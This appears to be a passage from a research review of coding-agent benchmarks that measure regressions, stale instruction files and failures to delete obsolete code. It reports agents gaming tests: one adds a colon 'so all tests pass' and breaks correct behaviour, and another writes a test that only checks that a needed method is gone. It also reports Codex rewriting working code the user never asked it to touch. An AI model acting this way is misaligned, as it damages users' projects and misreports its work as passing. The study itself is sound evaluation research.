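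Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, studied much longer conversations. They wrote a script for each of 20 machine-learning papers. The scripts average 57 requests and gradually reveal each paper's method to a coding agent without naming the paper. For comparison, the agent received the complete paper at the start. Claude Code and Codex each did every task both ways.

These scripts probably contain revisions, since the instructions for generating them start with a vague idea and allow a later step to replace one module with a better-designed one. The final score covers only the design in force at the end, not abandoned alternatives. However, Yan and colleagues do not label the revisions or score them separately, so the study cannot show whether replacing a module was harder than adding one.

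The main score is the average of two measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

IF50 = ½ × (MCF ÷ 4) + ½ × DIR

MCF is the average score, from 0 to 4, that a language model gave for how closely the code followed each of the 371 required components. DIR is the share of the functions and classes exposed by the program's separate modules that the combined program uses.

| Agent and condition | MCF | DIR | IF50 |
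|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gradual requests | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code, full paper | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex, gradual requests | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex, full paper | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Gradual requests lowered the main score by 0.116 on Claude Code and 0.071 on Codex. DIR accounts for almost all of the Codex loss and about two-thirds of the Claude Code loss. So on Codex, the program followed the required method about as well as before but used fewer of its own parts. Modules left over from abandoned ideas would lower DIR even if they had no effect on what the program does. Such unused code makes a project harder to maintain, but it is not a missed requirement or stale behaviour.

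The loss on Claude Code includes some failures to keep earlier work. By round 40 of one task, a request had specified how a model of large molecules should update three kinds of data. The agent built a module that did this correctly, but when it later assembled the complete program, it bypassed the module, dropped one of the three updates and changed another. No instruction had asked for these changes, so the failure resembles a regression more than a mishandled revision.

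The two conditions also differ in how much information the agent gets. The conversation explicitly states only about two-thirds of the components, and the agent has to infer most of the others, whereas the full paper describes the whole method in one place. The measured loss therefore combines the effects of incomplete information, a long conversation, inherited code and an unknown number of revisions.

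Yan and colleagues also built ProjectGuard, a tool that records design decisions and the code's structure and gives the agent a summary before each request. It updates earlier entries when the design changes. On Claude Code, it raised the MCF from 2.718 to 3.000, recovering 90% of the loss on that measure. Tracking the current design evidently helped, but the record covers both new and revised decisions, so this result does not separate corrections from extensions either.

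### An experiment that would isolate the instruction type

A direct test would start with copies of one working program and assign each copy an extension, a correction or a conflict. Each copy would get the same model, tools and time limit, and the correct edits would be about the same size. Earlier failures or different starting programs could then not explain any difference in pass rates.

Researchers can match the size of the edits, at least in small programs. Suppose the online shop calculates its standard delivery fee in one line and already records the weight of each parcel. Adding express delivery for 12 takes one new line. Charging for an order of exactly 50 means changing a comparison in the existing line, and charging by weight means replacing that line. In a large project, a change to a core assumption often affects many files, so researchers would have to choose conflicts that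 need only small edits, or make the other two edits larger, to avoid measuring size as well as type.

The tests should cover the new behaviour, the behaviour that must disappear and the behaviour that none of the three instructions affects. Using the same tests for unaffected behaviour in every copy would make the regression rates comparable. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate from 75% to 65% would require about 330 independent attempts per type. Repeated attempts at the same instruction tend to succeed or fail together, so the attempts should cover many different programs.

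*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on part of this question. The starting code, final requirements and tests stayed the same, and only the conversation leading to those requirements changed. The direct version states the final requirements once. Others repeat them, split them over several messages, replace an earlier rule, or cancel a temporary one.

In one of the five tasks, a program looks up stored secrets such as passwords. It must report an error if a required secret is missing and return a default value if an optional one is missing. In the replacement version, the user first asks for the old behaviour and then explicitly replaces it with these two rules. In one run the agent kept the old behaviour for required secrets, though it had handled the direct version correctly.

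Such failures did not lower the average. Across seven models, each run in two different harnesses, the pass rates were as follows.

| How the conversation states the requirements | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Directly | 78.8% |
| With a repetition | 75.8% |
| Split over several messages | 77.7% |
| By replacing an earlier rule | 81.1% |
| By cancelling a temporary rule | 80.3% |

The two versions with revisions scored slightly higher than the direct one. With only five tasks, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the direct version runs from 63.6% to 89.6%. Revisions could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

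Wu and colleagues put more weight on the 100 cases in which an agent succeeded on the direct version and had a valid result on all the others. In 35 of these cases, the agent failed at least one of the other four versions. Agents failed the repetition version 19 times, cancellation 13, splitting 11 and replacement 8, with some cases including more than one failure. Explicit replacement, which had the fewest failures, is the version closest to a correction or a conflict.

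Chance could account for much of the 35%. An agent that failed one run in ten at random would fail at least one of four further runs about 34% of the time, even if the wording never changed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the runs vary randomly and do not attribute the failures to revision. They ran every version three times, so their data could be used to measure how often an agent that succeeds on the direct version fails when it repeats that version.

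The agents in this experiment saw the whole conversation before they wrote any code, so the experiment tests whether an agent can work out which requirements still apply. Replacing a rule made this no harder on average in these five tasks. In a real project, an agent handling a correction may also have to change code that it wrote to satisfy the old rule, and any other code that depends on it.

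## Regressions over long chains of changes and their causes

An agent that stays on a project keeps editing code it wrote for earlier requests, and each edit can break some of that work. EvoCode-Bench records little of this breakage because of its fail-stop scoring. BOBA-Bench, a November 2026 benchmark from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gives ten models chains of 20 requests and sends the next request whether or not the last one succeeded.

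### Twenty requests without feedback

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Most of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain. A program built each request by grouping consecutive commits (saved changes) until the group altered both the tests and the rest of the code. It kept only groups with at least one fail-to-pass test. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a specification from the tests, without seeing the developers' code, and three models from different companies had to agree that the specification was sufficient. The median specification is 493 words long, and the developers' median change affected 73 lines.

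The agent gets each specification in a new conversation, along with the files it left after the previous request. It can't see the earlier specifications or the hidden tests, and it doesn't know it is working through a chain. When it submits, a separate program runs the hidden tests for every request so far, but nobody tells the agent the result.

The grader drops an old test once the developers' own code no longer passes it. By the end of the chains, it has dropped 24.5% of the tests that came with earlier requests. The grader therefore doesn't penalize an agent for replacing behaviour that the developers also replaced.

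Each model attempted every chain eight times. The table gives the results for seven of the ten models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Final code passes every test (%) | Passes, with no failure along the way (%) | At least one regression along the way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 35.1 |
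| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 42.4 |
| Average of all ten | 51.4 | 39.6 | 35.2 |

On average, agents completed 51% of chains when judged only by the final code. The paper reports a stricter score of 39%, which also requires that the agent never missed a request or broke a passing test along the way. Between 23% and 43% of attempts included at least one regression, counting regressions that the agent later repaired.

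The same models complete about 95% of single requests when they start from the developers' code. Much of the drop from 95% to 51% comes from the chance of failure adding up over a chain. An agent with an independent 95% chance on each request would get through 20 without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the stricter score. The 95% is also somewhat inflated because it covers only points in a chain that the model could reach by completing all the earlier requests itself, with retries, which are probably easier than average.

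Failures build up at a fairly steady rate. When everything earlier still passed, Opus 5.5 failed about 2.8% of requests. At that rate, 57% of 20-request chains would have no failure, and 55.7% of its first attempts had none. For all ten models, the rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five.

### Regressions among first and later failures

The share of failures that are regressions depends on which failures are counted. The next table covers each model's first attempt at every chain and uses only the test results. A failure counts as a regression if an older test breaks, even when some of the request's own tests also fail.

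| Failures | Number | Only the request's own tests fail | Only older tests fail | Both | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in a chain | 1,645 | 55.6% | 38.5% | 5.9% | 44.4% |
| Later in a chain | 3,142 | 78.6% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 21.4% |
| All | 4,787 | 70.7% | 24.1% | 5.2% | 29.3% |

When a language model labeled the same failures, the shares were similar, at 44% of first failures and 28% of all failures. They rose to 48% and 31% after a second model rechecked the doubtful cases.

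The first failure in a chain is the better guide to how often failures are regressions, because every earlier test was passing when the agent began that change. After that, some tests are already failing and can't break again, and faulty code makes the next request's own tests more likely to fail. Both effects lower the share of later failures that are regressions.

Regressions are still uncommon on any one request. Agents broke older behaviour on about 2.5% of the 55,545 graded requests and failed the request's own tests on about 6.5%. However, in 38.5% of first failures, the requested feature passed all its tests and only older behaviour broke, so a user who tried only the new feature would not have noticed the regression.

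Agents mostly broke behaviour they had recently added or changed themselves. Of the 731 regressions that were the first failure in their chain, 624 (85%) broke a test that an earlier request in the chain had added or changed. The most recent such request was typically three requests earlier, and in 35% of cases it was at least five earlier. Only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point passed again by the end of the chain, usually after one or two more requests.

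### How agents break behaviour the request did not touch

The appendix to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* traces two regressions in detail. The researchers chose these cases for clarity, so the cases illustrate possible causes but don't show how common each cause is.

The first comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 added three decorators, which are markers written above a function to change how the program treats it. The "argument" or "option" decorator alone turned a function into a command. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function, with the "command" decorator completing the registration. It didn't mention using "argument" or "option" alone.

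GPT-5.6 received request 9 in a new conversation. It checked the project's history for behaviour to preserve and found that the decorators came from the latest commit, its own work on request 8. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote two of them so that they only stored information for the third. The decorators worked when combined, and the visible tests for that part of the library passed. But a function with a single "argument" or "option" decorator no longer became a command, and two hidden tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

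It is debatable whether this case is a regression. If the "command" decorator completes the registration, a reader could reasonably infer that the other decorators no longer register anything on their own. Request 9 would then be a correction, and the old tests would be obsolete. The benchmark counts it as a regression because the developers' version supported both uses. Of the 24 graded attempts at this request, 12 passed.

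In the second case, from a project called lkml, the agent broke a required output format to satisfy obsolete tests. Requests 2 and 3 required certain output to begin with a name, a space and an opening brace. Request 4 was only for a new function that writes lists. Claude Fable 5 added it correctly and ran the project's visible tests, two of which failed because they still required a colon after the name. The agent confirmed that these tests had been failing before its edit, but it added the colon anyway "so all tests pass". This made the hidden tests for requests 2 and 3 fail. The agent restored the right format three requests later.

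The developers had updated those two visible tests as part of request 2. BOBA-Bench hides such updates, and agents are instructed not to modify tests, so the old versions stayed in the workspace. In an ordinary project, someone would usually have updated them along with the code, making this regression less likely. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the tests for earlier requests in the workspace, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 completed the next request 4 to 5 points more often. The visible tests may have helped by exposing regressions and by revealing names that later tests require.

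Agents ran some tests on 97% of requests, but a passing run was weak evidence that the work was right. Submissions made after a passing run failed the request's own hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood a request can write tests with the same misunderstanding. The project's visible tests also don't cover what earlier requests added unless the agent wrote tests for those additions at the time.

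Some of the recorded failures are not the agent's fault, so the counts of both missed requirements and regressions may be somewhat too high. When the second model reran the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. However, nobody rechecked those judgements, and in nearly all the doubtful cases another attempt at the same request had passed.

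### Why the regression share is so much larger than in EvoCode-Bench

In EvoCode-Bench, regressions made up 2.4% to 11.2% of failures, depending on the kind of instruction. The comparable BOBA-Bench figure is the 44.4% for first failures, because a run that stops at its first failure records no later ones.

Newer models are unlikely to account for much of this gap. In BOBA-Bench, regressions made up 38.6% of first failures for Opus 4.8, the weakest model, and 44.0% for Opus 5.5, the strongest. The best model in EvoCode-Bench was Opus 4.7, only one version before Opus 4.8, and regressions caused at most 13% of failures in its tier.

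The original test suites in BOBA-Bench are mostly small, with a median of 97 lines of test code. Larger suites would give agents more old behaviour to break than in EvoCode-Bench, where agents often start with no program at all. Only 103 of the 731 first-failure regressions broke original tests alone. Counting just the regressions that broke an earlier request's tests, the share is still 38%.

The new conversation for each request probably matters more. In EvoCode-Bench, the agent works in one session and can look back at earlier instructions. In BOBA-Bench, it has to infer from the code which behaviour somebody once asked for, as GPT-5.6 tried to do in cleo. The BOBA-Bench researchers had previously run the same chains in one continuous conversation. Four models tested both ways completed all 20 requests without a failure in 44% to 66% of chains in the continuous conversation, and in 33%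 to 36% on their first attempts when each request started a new one. The two sets of runs also used different stopping rules, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

In another experiment, researchers gave three models the next request after a missed one, either in the same conversation or in a new one. Starting a new conversation changed the failure rate on the next request's own tests by between −1.2 and +4.1 points. If forgetting does so little harm to new work, much of the harm it does over a whole chain may come from breaking old work. The experiment did not measure regressions, though, so this is a guess.

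Labelling also contributes to the gap, because an old test that stops passing always counts as a regression in BOBA-Bench, whereas some regressions in EvoCode-Bench may carry the overlapping label "missed requirement". But for labelling alone to explain the gap, about 40% of the missed requirements on extension rounds and about 32% of those on correction rounds would have to be regressions. These percentages are based on the 38.5% of first failures in BOBA-Bench where only older tests failed, which excludes cases where both older and newer tests failed.

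The rate of missed requirements may explain more than any of these. Regressions make up a larger share of failures when other kinds of failure become rarer, even if regressions are no more frequent. In EvoCode-Bench's single-round test, models failed between 43% and 48% of rounds 3 to 8 on average. If the regression shares from the multi-round runs also apply there, agents broke something on roughly 1% to 5% of rounds. BOBA-Bench's 2.5% falls within that range. The two benchmarks clearly differ in how often agents miss the new requirement, which happens on only 6.5% of BOBA-Bench's requests.

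On this reading, better agents and clearer specifications reduce missed requirements first, so regressions make up a larger share of the remaining failures. A rise in that share doesn't by itself show that a team's agent is breaking old code more often.

### The same task on the developers' code and on the agent's own

When an agent does worse on its own earlier code, the code may already be wrong, or it may work but be hard to change. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two causes.

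The SWE-Maintain benchmark has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. The second and third tasks in each sequence run twice, once on code that contains the developers' earlier changes and once on code that contains the agent's own. The instruction, agent and hidden tests are the same both times, and each task starts in a new session. Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with GPT-5.6-Luna and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of results.

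When agents built on their own earlier code, they solved the new task 5.6 points less often. The gap was 14.0 points when the final code also had to pass the tests for earlier tasks. Chance differences between runs don't explain the loss, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, and in the opposite direction.

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's inherited code passed all earlier tests.

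| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | New task solved, own code minus developers' (points) | All tests pass, developers' code | All tests pass, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The fall from 23.7% to 1.9% is partly due to how success is defined, because an agent that inherits a failing test can pass everything only by repairing a fault that nobody has mentioned. But agents in this group also solved the new task 7.6 points less often, a measure that doesn't count inherited failures against them. Some inherited failures arose because the agent had used different names from the developers. Where the inherited code ran properly and only produced wrong results, agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often.

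In one example, an agent's mistake spread from one task to the next. The agent had to add a function that accepts text directly to a library for reading file differences. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent found its earlier code, copied the method and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, which treated the text like an open file, it solved the second task.

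When the inherited code passed every earlier test, agents did no measurably worse on their own code than on the developers'. They passed all tests 2.3 percentage points more often on their own code (95% interval −0.9 to +5.5), and 2.7 points more often when tasks that the earlier changes had already solved were excluded. Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from failures the agent inherits, and that working agent code is as good a starting point as the developers'.

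The data support most of this conclusion. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −4.0 to +1.1 points, so a small disadvantage is still possible. The 647 pairs also come from easier sequences, as the high success rate on the developers' code indicates. Code that fails its tests may also be badly organised, in which case the 7.6-point loss would combine both causes.

Code can also pass every test when it is written and cause failures later. One task in a scheduling library was to support Python 3, which had dropped the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project relied on the developers' definition, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version because the name was not defined.

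SWE-Maintain provides little evidence about corrections. Of its 200 second and third tasks, 106 extend earlier behaviour, 25 depend on it and 55 are independent of it. Only 14 modify it, and the paper does not report those separately. The changes are also small, with a median of 17 lines. An agent can often add a feature without touching its earlier code much, but a correction forces it to edit that code, so any awkwardness in the code would probably matter more.

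### Human code, checked agent code and unchecked agent code

BOBA-Bench includes a similar comparison over longer histories, in which an agent attempted a request on top of either the developers' code or its own. The agent had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests, so both starting points passed them. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged about 1 percentage point lower on the agent's own code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The loss was statistically clear for three models, at roughly 3 to 4 points.

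If working agent code gradually became harder to extend, the gap should widen as the history gets longer. For the first five models tested, the gap after 14 completed requests ranged from −3.3 to +2.8 points, and every interval included zero. But the intervals are wide, and many histories never reached 14 completed requests. Depending on the model, between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects produced no usable comparison at any length.

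The benchmark's builders also removed 14 chains after seeing evaluation results. In each, a model had failed a hidden test when it started from its own code but passed the same test when it started from the developers' code. The builders said the test relied on details of the developers' version that the specification didn't mention. That may be a fair reason, but removing cases in which agent code was the worse starting point makes the two kinds of code look more alike.

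Agents did much worse when they built on unchecked code. The researchers took requests that an agent had submitted as finished but that had failed the hidden tests, and let the agent go straight on to the next request. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests.

| Model | Usual failure rate after a request that passed | Requests after a miss, from the developers' code | The same requests, from the agent's faulty code |
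|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% |

Comparing the first and last columns overstates the harm for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because the requests that follow a miss are harder than usual for them. Both fail these requests about 13% of the time even when they start from the developers' code. In the fairer comparison, between the last two columns, the faulty code raises the failure rate by 9, 15 and 19 points, though the interval for Fable 5 includes zero. These figures are rough estimates because the runs from the developers' code also used new conversations and, for two of the models, different settings.

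Like SWE-Maintain, this comparison suggests that unrepaired mistakes are the larger problem. It explains why a bare "verification failed" message can help with later requests, if it leads the agent to repair the fault before building on it.

An experiment with older models had less favourable results for agent code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of selected functions from real projects and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the existing tests and did not already solve the next task. The agent then attempted that next task on both its own version and the original human one.

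The four models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, each attempted tasks from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, the agent solved fewer tasks on its own code, by up to 13.1 points. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Each task ran only once per version, and some groups were very small, so the individual figures are rough.

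Better models since then may explain some of the difference from BOBA-Bench. The checks also differed. In BOBA-Bench, each request's specification and hidden tests come from the same source, and the agent's work had to pass those tests before the comparison began. Patel and colleagues relied on the project's existing tests. They found that the clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the agent's code checked its input and handled errors, while standard measures of complexity mostly didn't predict failure. A function that rejects slightly different input can pass the old tests and still be wrong for the next task. The inherited code then has an undetected fault, which is a different problem from correct code that is badly organised.

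### Worse structure with little effect on the next result

The strongest evidence that agents' code becomes harder to work with comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 programming problems with 196 rounds in total. An agent starts with an empty workspace, builds a program and extends it over three to eight rounds. The instructions describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code and must build on that structure in later rounds. In one problem, a search tool first handles Python files, then JavaScript and C++, and later three more languages. If the agent writes Python-specific code throughout the first version, each later round becomes harder.

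Orlanski and colleagues measured two aspects of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far complexity has gathered in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every added branch. Each function f gets a weight:

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f)

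Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and five functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. It wrote nearly identical blocks of code to handle seven command-line options and never moved the shared steps into a separate function.

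The agents' programs averaged 0.68 on erosion and 0.44 on verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written projects. Erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects' histories. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grows about five times faster in agent code, but they compare one round of a new program with one step between sampled commits in an established project. A round usually adds a whole feature, while a commit may change a few lines, so the difference in speed is hard to interpret.

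These results don't contradict SWE-Maintain or BOBA-Bench, because worse structure need not lead to more failed tests. In SlopCodeBench, a program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate in the next round (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next round's cost (0.167). Total lines of code correlated more strongly with both the pass rate (−0.212) and cost (0.502). Agents seem able to work around untidy code most of the time, at some extra expense. The average cost of a round more than doubled from the first to the last, although later rounds also involve larger programs and different work.

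The code's history also differs between the benchmarks. SWE-Maintain adds one or two small changes to an organised project, which gives poor structure little time to build up. When agents solved a task starting both from their own earlier code and from developers' code, they used only about 3% more tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) on their own. BOBA-Bench's chains are longer, but they also start from developers' code, and a typical request changes fewer than a hundred lines. In SlopCodeBench, the agent chose the whole design.

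Inherited failures are common in SlopCodeBench as well. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed the current round's own tests 28.1% of the time, but only 14.8% when all earlier tests were included. No model completed every round of any problem. The benchmark never runs a later round from a clean solution, so it can't show how many failures came from poor structure and how many from earlier mistakes.

Orlanski and colleagues tested this more directly by giving three OpenAI models an additional instruction to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code. The code became much cleaner, but the models did not pass more rounds.

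| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | All tests pass, basic prompt | All tests pass, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

Another prompt had the agent write a plan before coding. It also reduced erosion, but the share of rounds passing all tests fell by 3.6 points on average. Across the two prompts, the cost per round rose by about 12%. The code generally started out cleaner but still deteriorated from round to round, except that GPT-5.4's code improved under the quality prompt.

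If poor structure caused most of the failures, halving erosion should have raised the pass rate. It may have helped a little, but the longer instructions may also have distracted the models from the task. The fall for GPT-5.5 was only 11 of 196 rounds. Clean code might also help only after many more rounds, or when a person has to read it. None of these experiments asked human programmers to continue an agent's work.

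## When old code, tests or documents contradict the current requirement

When a requirement changes, traces of the old one often remain. After the online shop switches to weight-based delivery, the code may still contain the rule that orders above 50 ship free, a test may still expect it, and the project's AGENTS.md file may still describe it. The next agent to work on the shop finds two rules and has to decide which is current. EvoCode-Bench records only the results of such decisions, classing 14.9% of failures on conflict rounds as stale behaviour. Other researchers have planted contradictions to compare what agents do with and without them.

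### Outdated instruction files

Developers often change code without updating the instruction file that describes it (AGENTS.md for many agents, CLAUDE.md for Claude Code). *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a check of 356 public projects that flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of them.

For their own experiment, they built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used Python's logging tools. Each project had passing tests and a request for a new feature that involved four or five choices between such conventions. The file prescribed each convention in some projects, and the code used it in others, so a model's own preferences could not explain the result.

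Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol attempted every project twice unmodified and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file. That sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
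|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Claude Code runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices matched the outdated file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain text constants to match the file, and the original tests could no longer import `Column`. The user had asked only for a new feature, but any other code that relied on `Column` would also have broken.

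Xu and Wu attribute the preference for the instruction file over the code to how each reaches the model. The agent software delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't vary how the file reached the model, so other causes, such as the file's commanding tone, remain possible.

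The added sentence is good advice only when the code is up to date, as it was in all 40 projects. Suppose the shop's owner puts the weight-based fee in AGENTS.md and then asks for a page that quotes delivery prices. The code still charges by order value, so an agent that followed the code would use the old rule for the new page. In the EvoCode-Bench tasks that keep requirements in project files, those files also hold the current requirements.

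*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested projects in which a written standard conflicted with the code and had the better rule. For example, the standard required whole cents for amounts of money, while the code used floating-point division, which can cause rounding errors. Across 39 trials, agents followed the document on every decision where the two conflicted. They still followed it when the document required the worse practice and the code used the better one. The agents seem to have chosen by the type of source rather than the quality of the rule.

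In another comparison, agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with good existing code, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard demanded the worse form. Deleting a wrong standard therefore helps, but the agents did not reliably copy good code when it was their only guide. An explicit instruction to follow the code, like Xu and Wu's sentence, may help more than deleting the wrong standard, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

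*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that agents follow the guidance in instruction files more often than not, but that they follow some instructions consistently and others never. The 90.1% rate applies to short coding conventions in small projects, and rates for other kinds of instruction may be quite different.

### Outdated paths and commands

Code that follows an outdated convention still runs, but an outdated path or command stops working. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three such lines from real projects. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected, or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

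| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line when the task led them to it. Nearly every agent tried the old test command because every bug fix ends with running the tests, but none of the tasks required the file in the third row. Removing an outdated line did not always help, because in 20 runs the agents guessed the old folder's name from the code's structure.

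The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, so the outdated lines mainly made extra work for them. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with the old test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only statistically significant difference in effort within a single case, and it is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Old code beside its replacement

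When old code contradicts the current requirement, the agent has to delete it. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, studied repairs to real projects in which the right edit included deleting lines. Models edited the correct file for over 92% of those lines, but deleted only 44.6% to 51.6% of the lines themselves. Training seems to be part of the reason, since adding 12,800 examples of deletion to a small model's training data reduced its tendency to keep unwanted code by 13.9 points on a test of deletion.

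In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents delete code across whole projects. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 open-source Python projects and put it back into the latest versions, beside the code that had replaced it. They kept the cases in which this made at least one passing test file fail, which gave 200 tasks. An agent can solve every task just by deleting the restored code, but on average it has to find 257 lines across about 16 files.

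GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, passed all the hidden tests in 23% of tasks, though it deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average. Across all seven models, the agent deleted nothing in only 2.1% of the 1,201 failed runs. The one-hour limit ended about a third of the failed runs, but none of GPT-6 Astra's, so lack of time does not explain its low score.

Some agents kept dead code. In a task from Jedi, a library that suggests code completions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an old method for saving an object's state and wrote a matching method to restore the state. The correct solution deletes the old method. Other agents deleted code that the project still needed. In explainshell, a tool that explains shell commands, Kimi K3 removed a required method and then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. That test passed, but a hidden test that called the method failed.

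Regressions often came with progress. In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed before the agent began, so a regression was possible. Agents broke at least one of those files in 115 runs, about 15% of the total. In 72 of the 115, the agent also fixed at least one failing file. Someone who reran only the tests that had been failing would have seen an improvement in those 72 runs and missed the regressions.

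The agents in these runs had explicit instructions to remove obsolete code. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues gave three models 40 of the tasks with a general request to find and fix what was wrong. Recovery in the next table is the average share of failing test files that the agent repaired. A run that broke a passing file scored zero.

| Model | Obsolete lines deleted, cleanup request | Obsolete lines deleted, repair request | Recovery, cleanup request | Recovery, repair request |
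|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

With the general request, the agents deleted at most about half as much obsolete code, but recovery changed by only a few points. They mostly repaired the symptoms and left the rest of the old code in place. Much of that code may never run, but an agent that reads it later could mistake it for a current rule, as DeepSeek did in Jedi.

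RepoClean probably makes the agent's choice harder than it would be in ordinary work. The restored code can be hundreds of commits old, and it returns all at once. RepoClean also removes the project's history, where an agent could normally check which version came later. The agent isn't told what changed, whereas a user who sends a conflict instruction at least states the new rule.

### A user's conflicting edit

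Sometimes the contradiction appears while the agent is working, because someone else edits the same files. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-Touch, which adds such edits to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent reaches the relevant code, a simulated user changes about seven lines in a way that looks sensible but conflicts with the issue the agent is fixing. The user then sends a message defending the change. The user can make the same edit up to three times, and by the third message insists that the agent stop reverting it.

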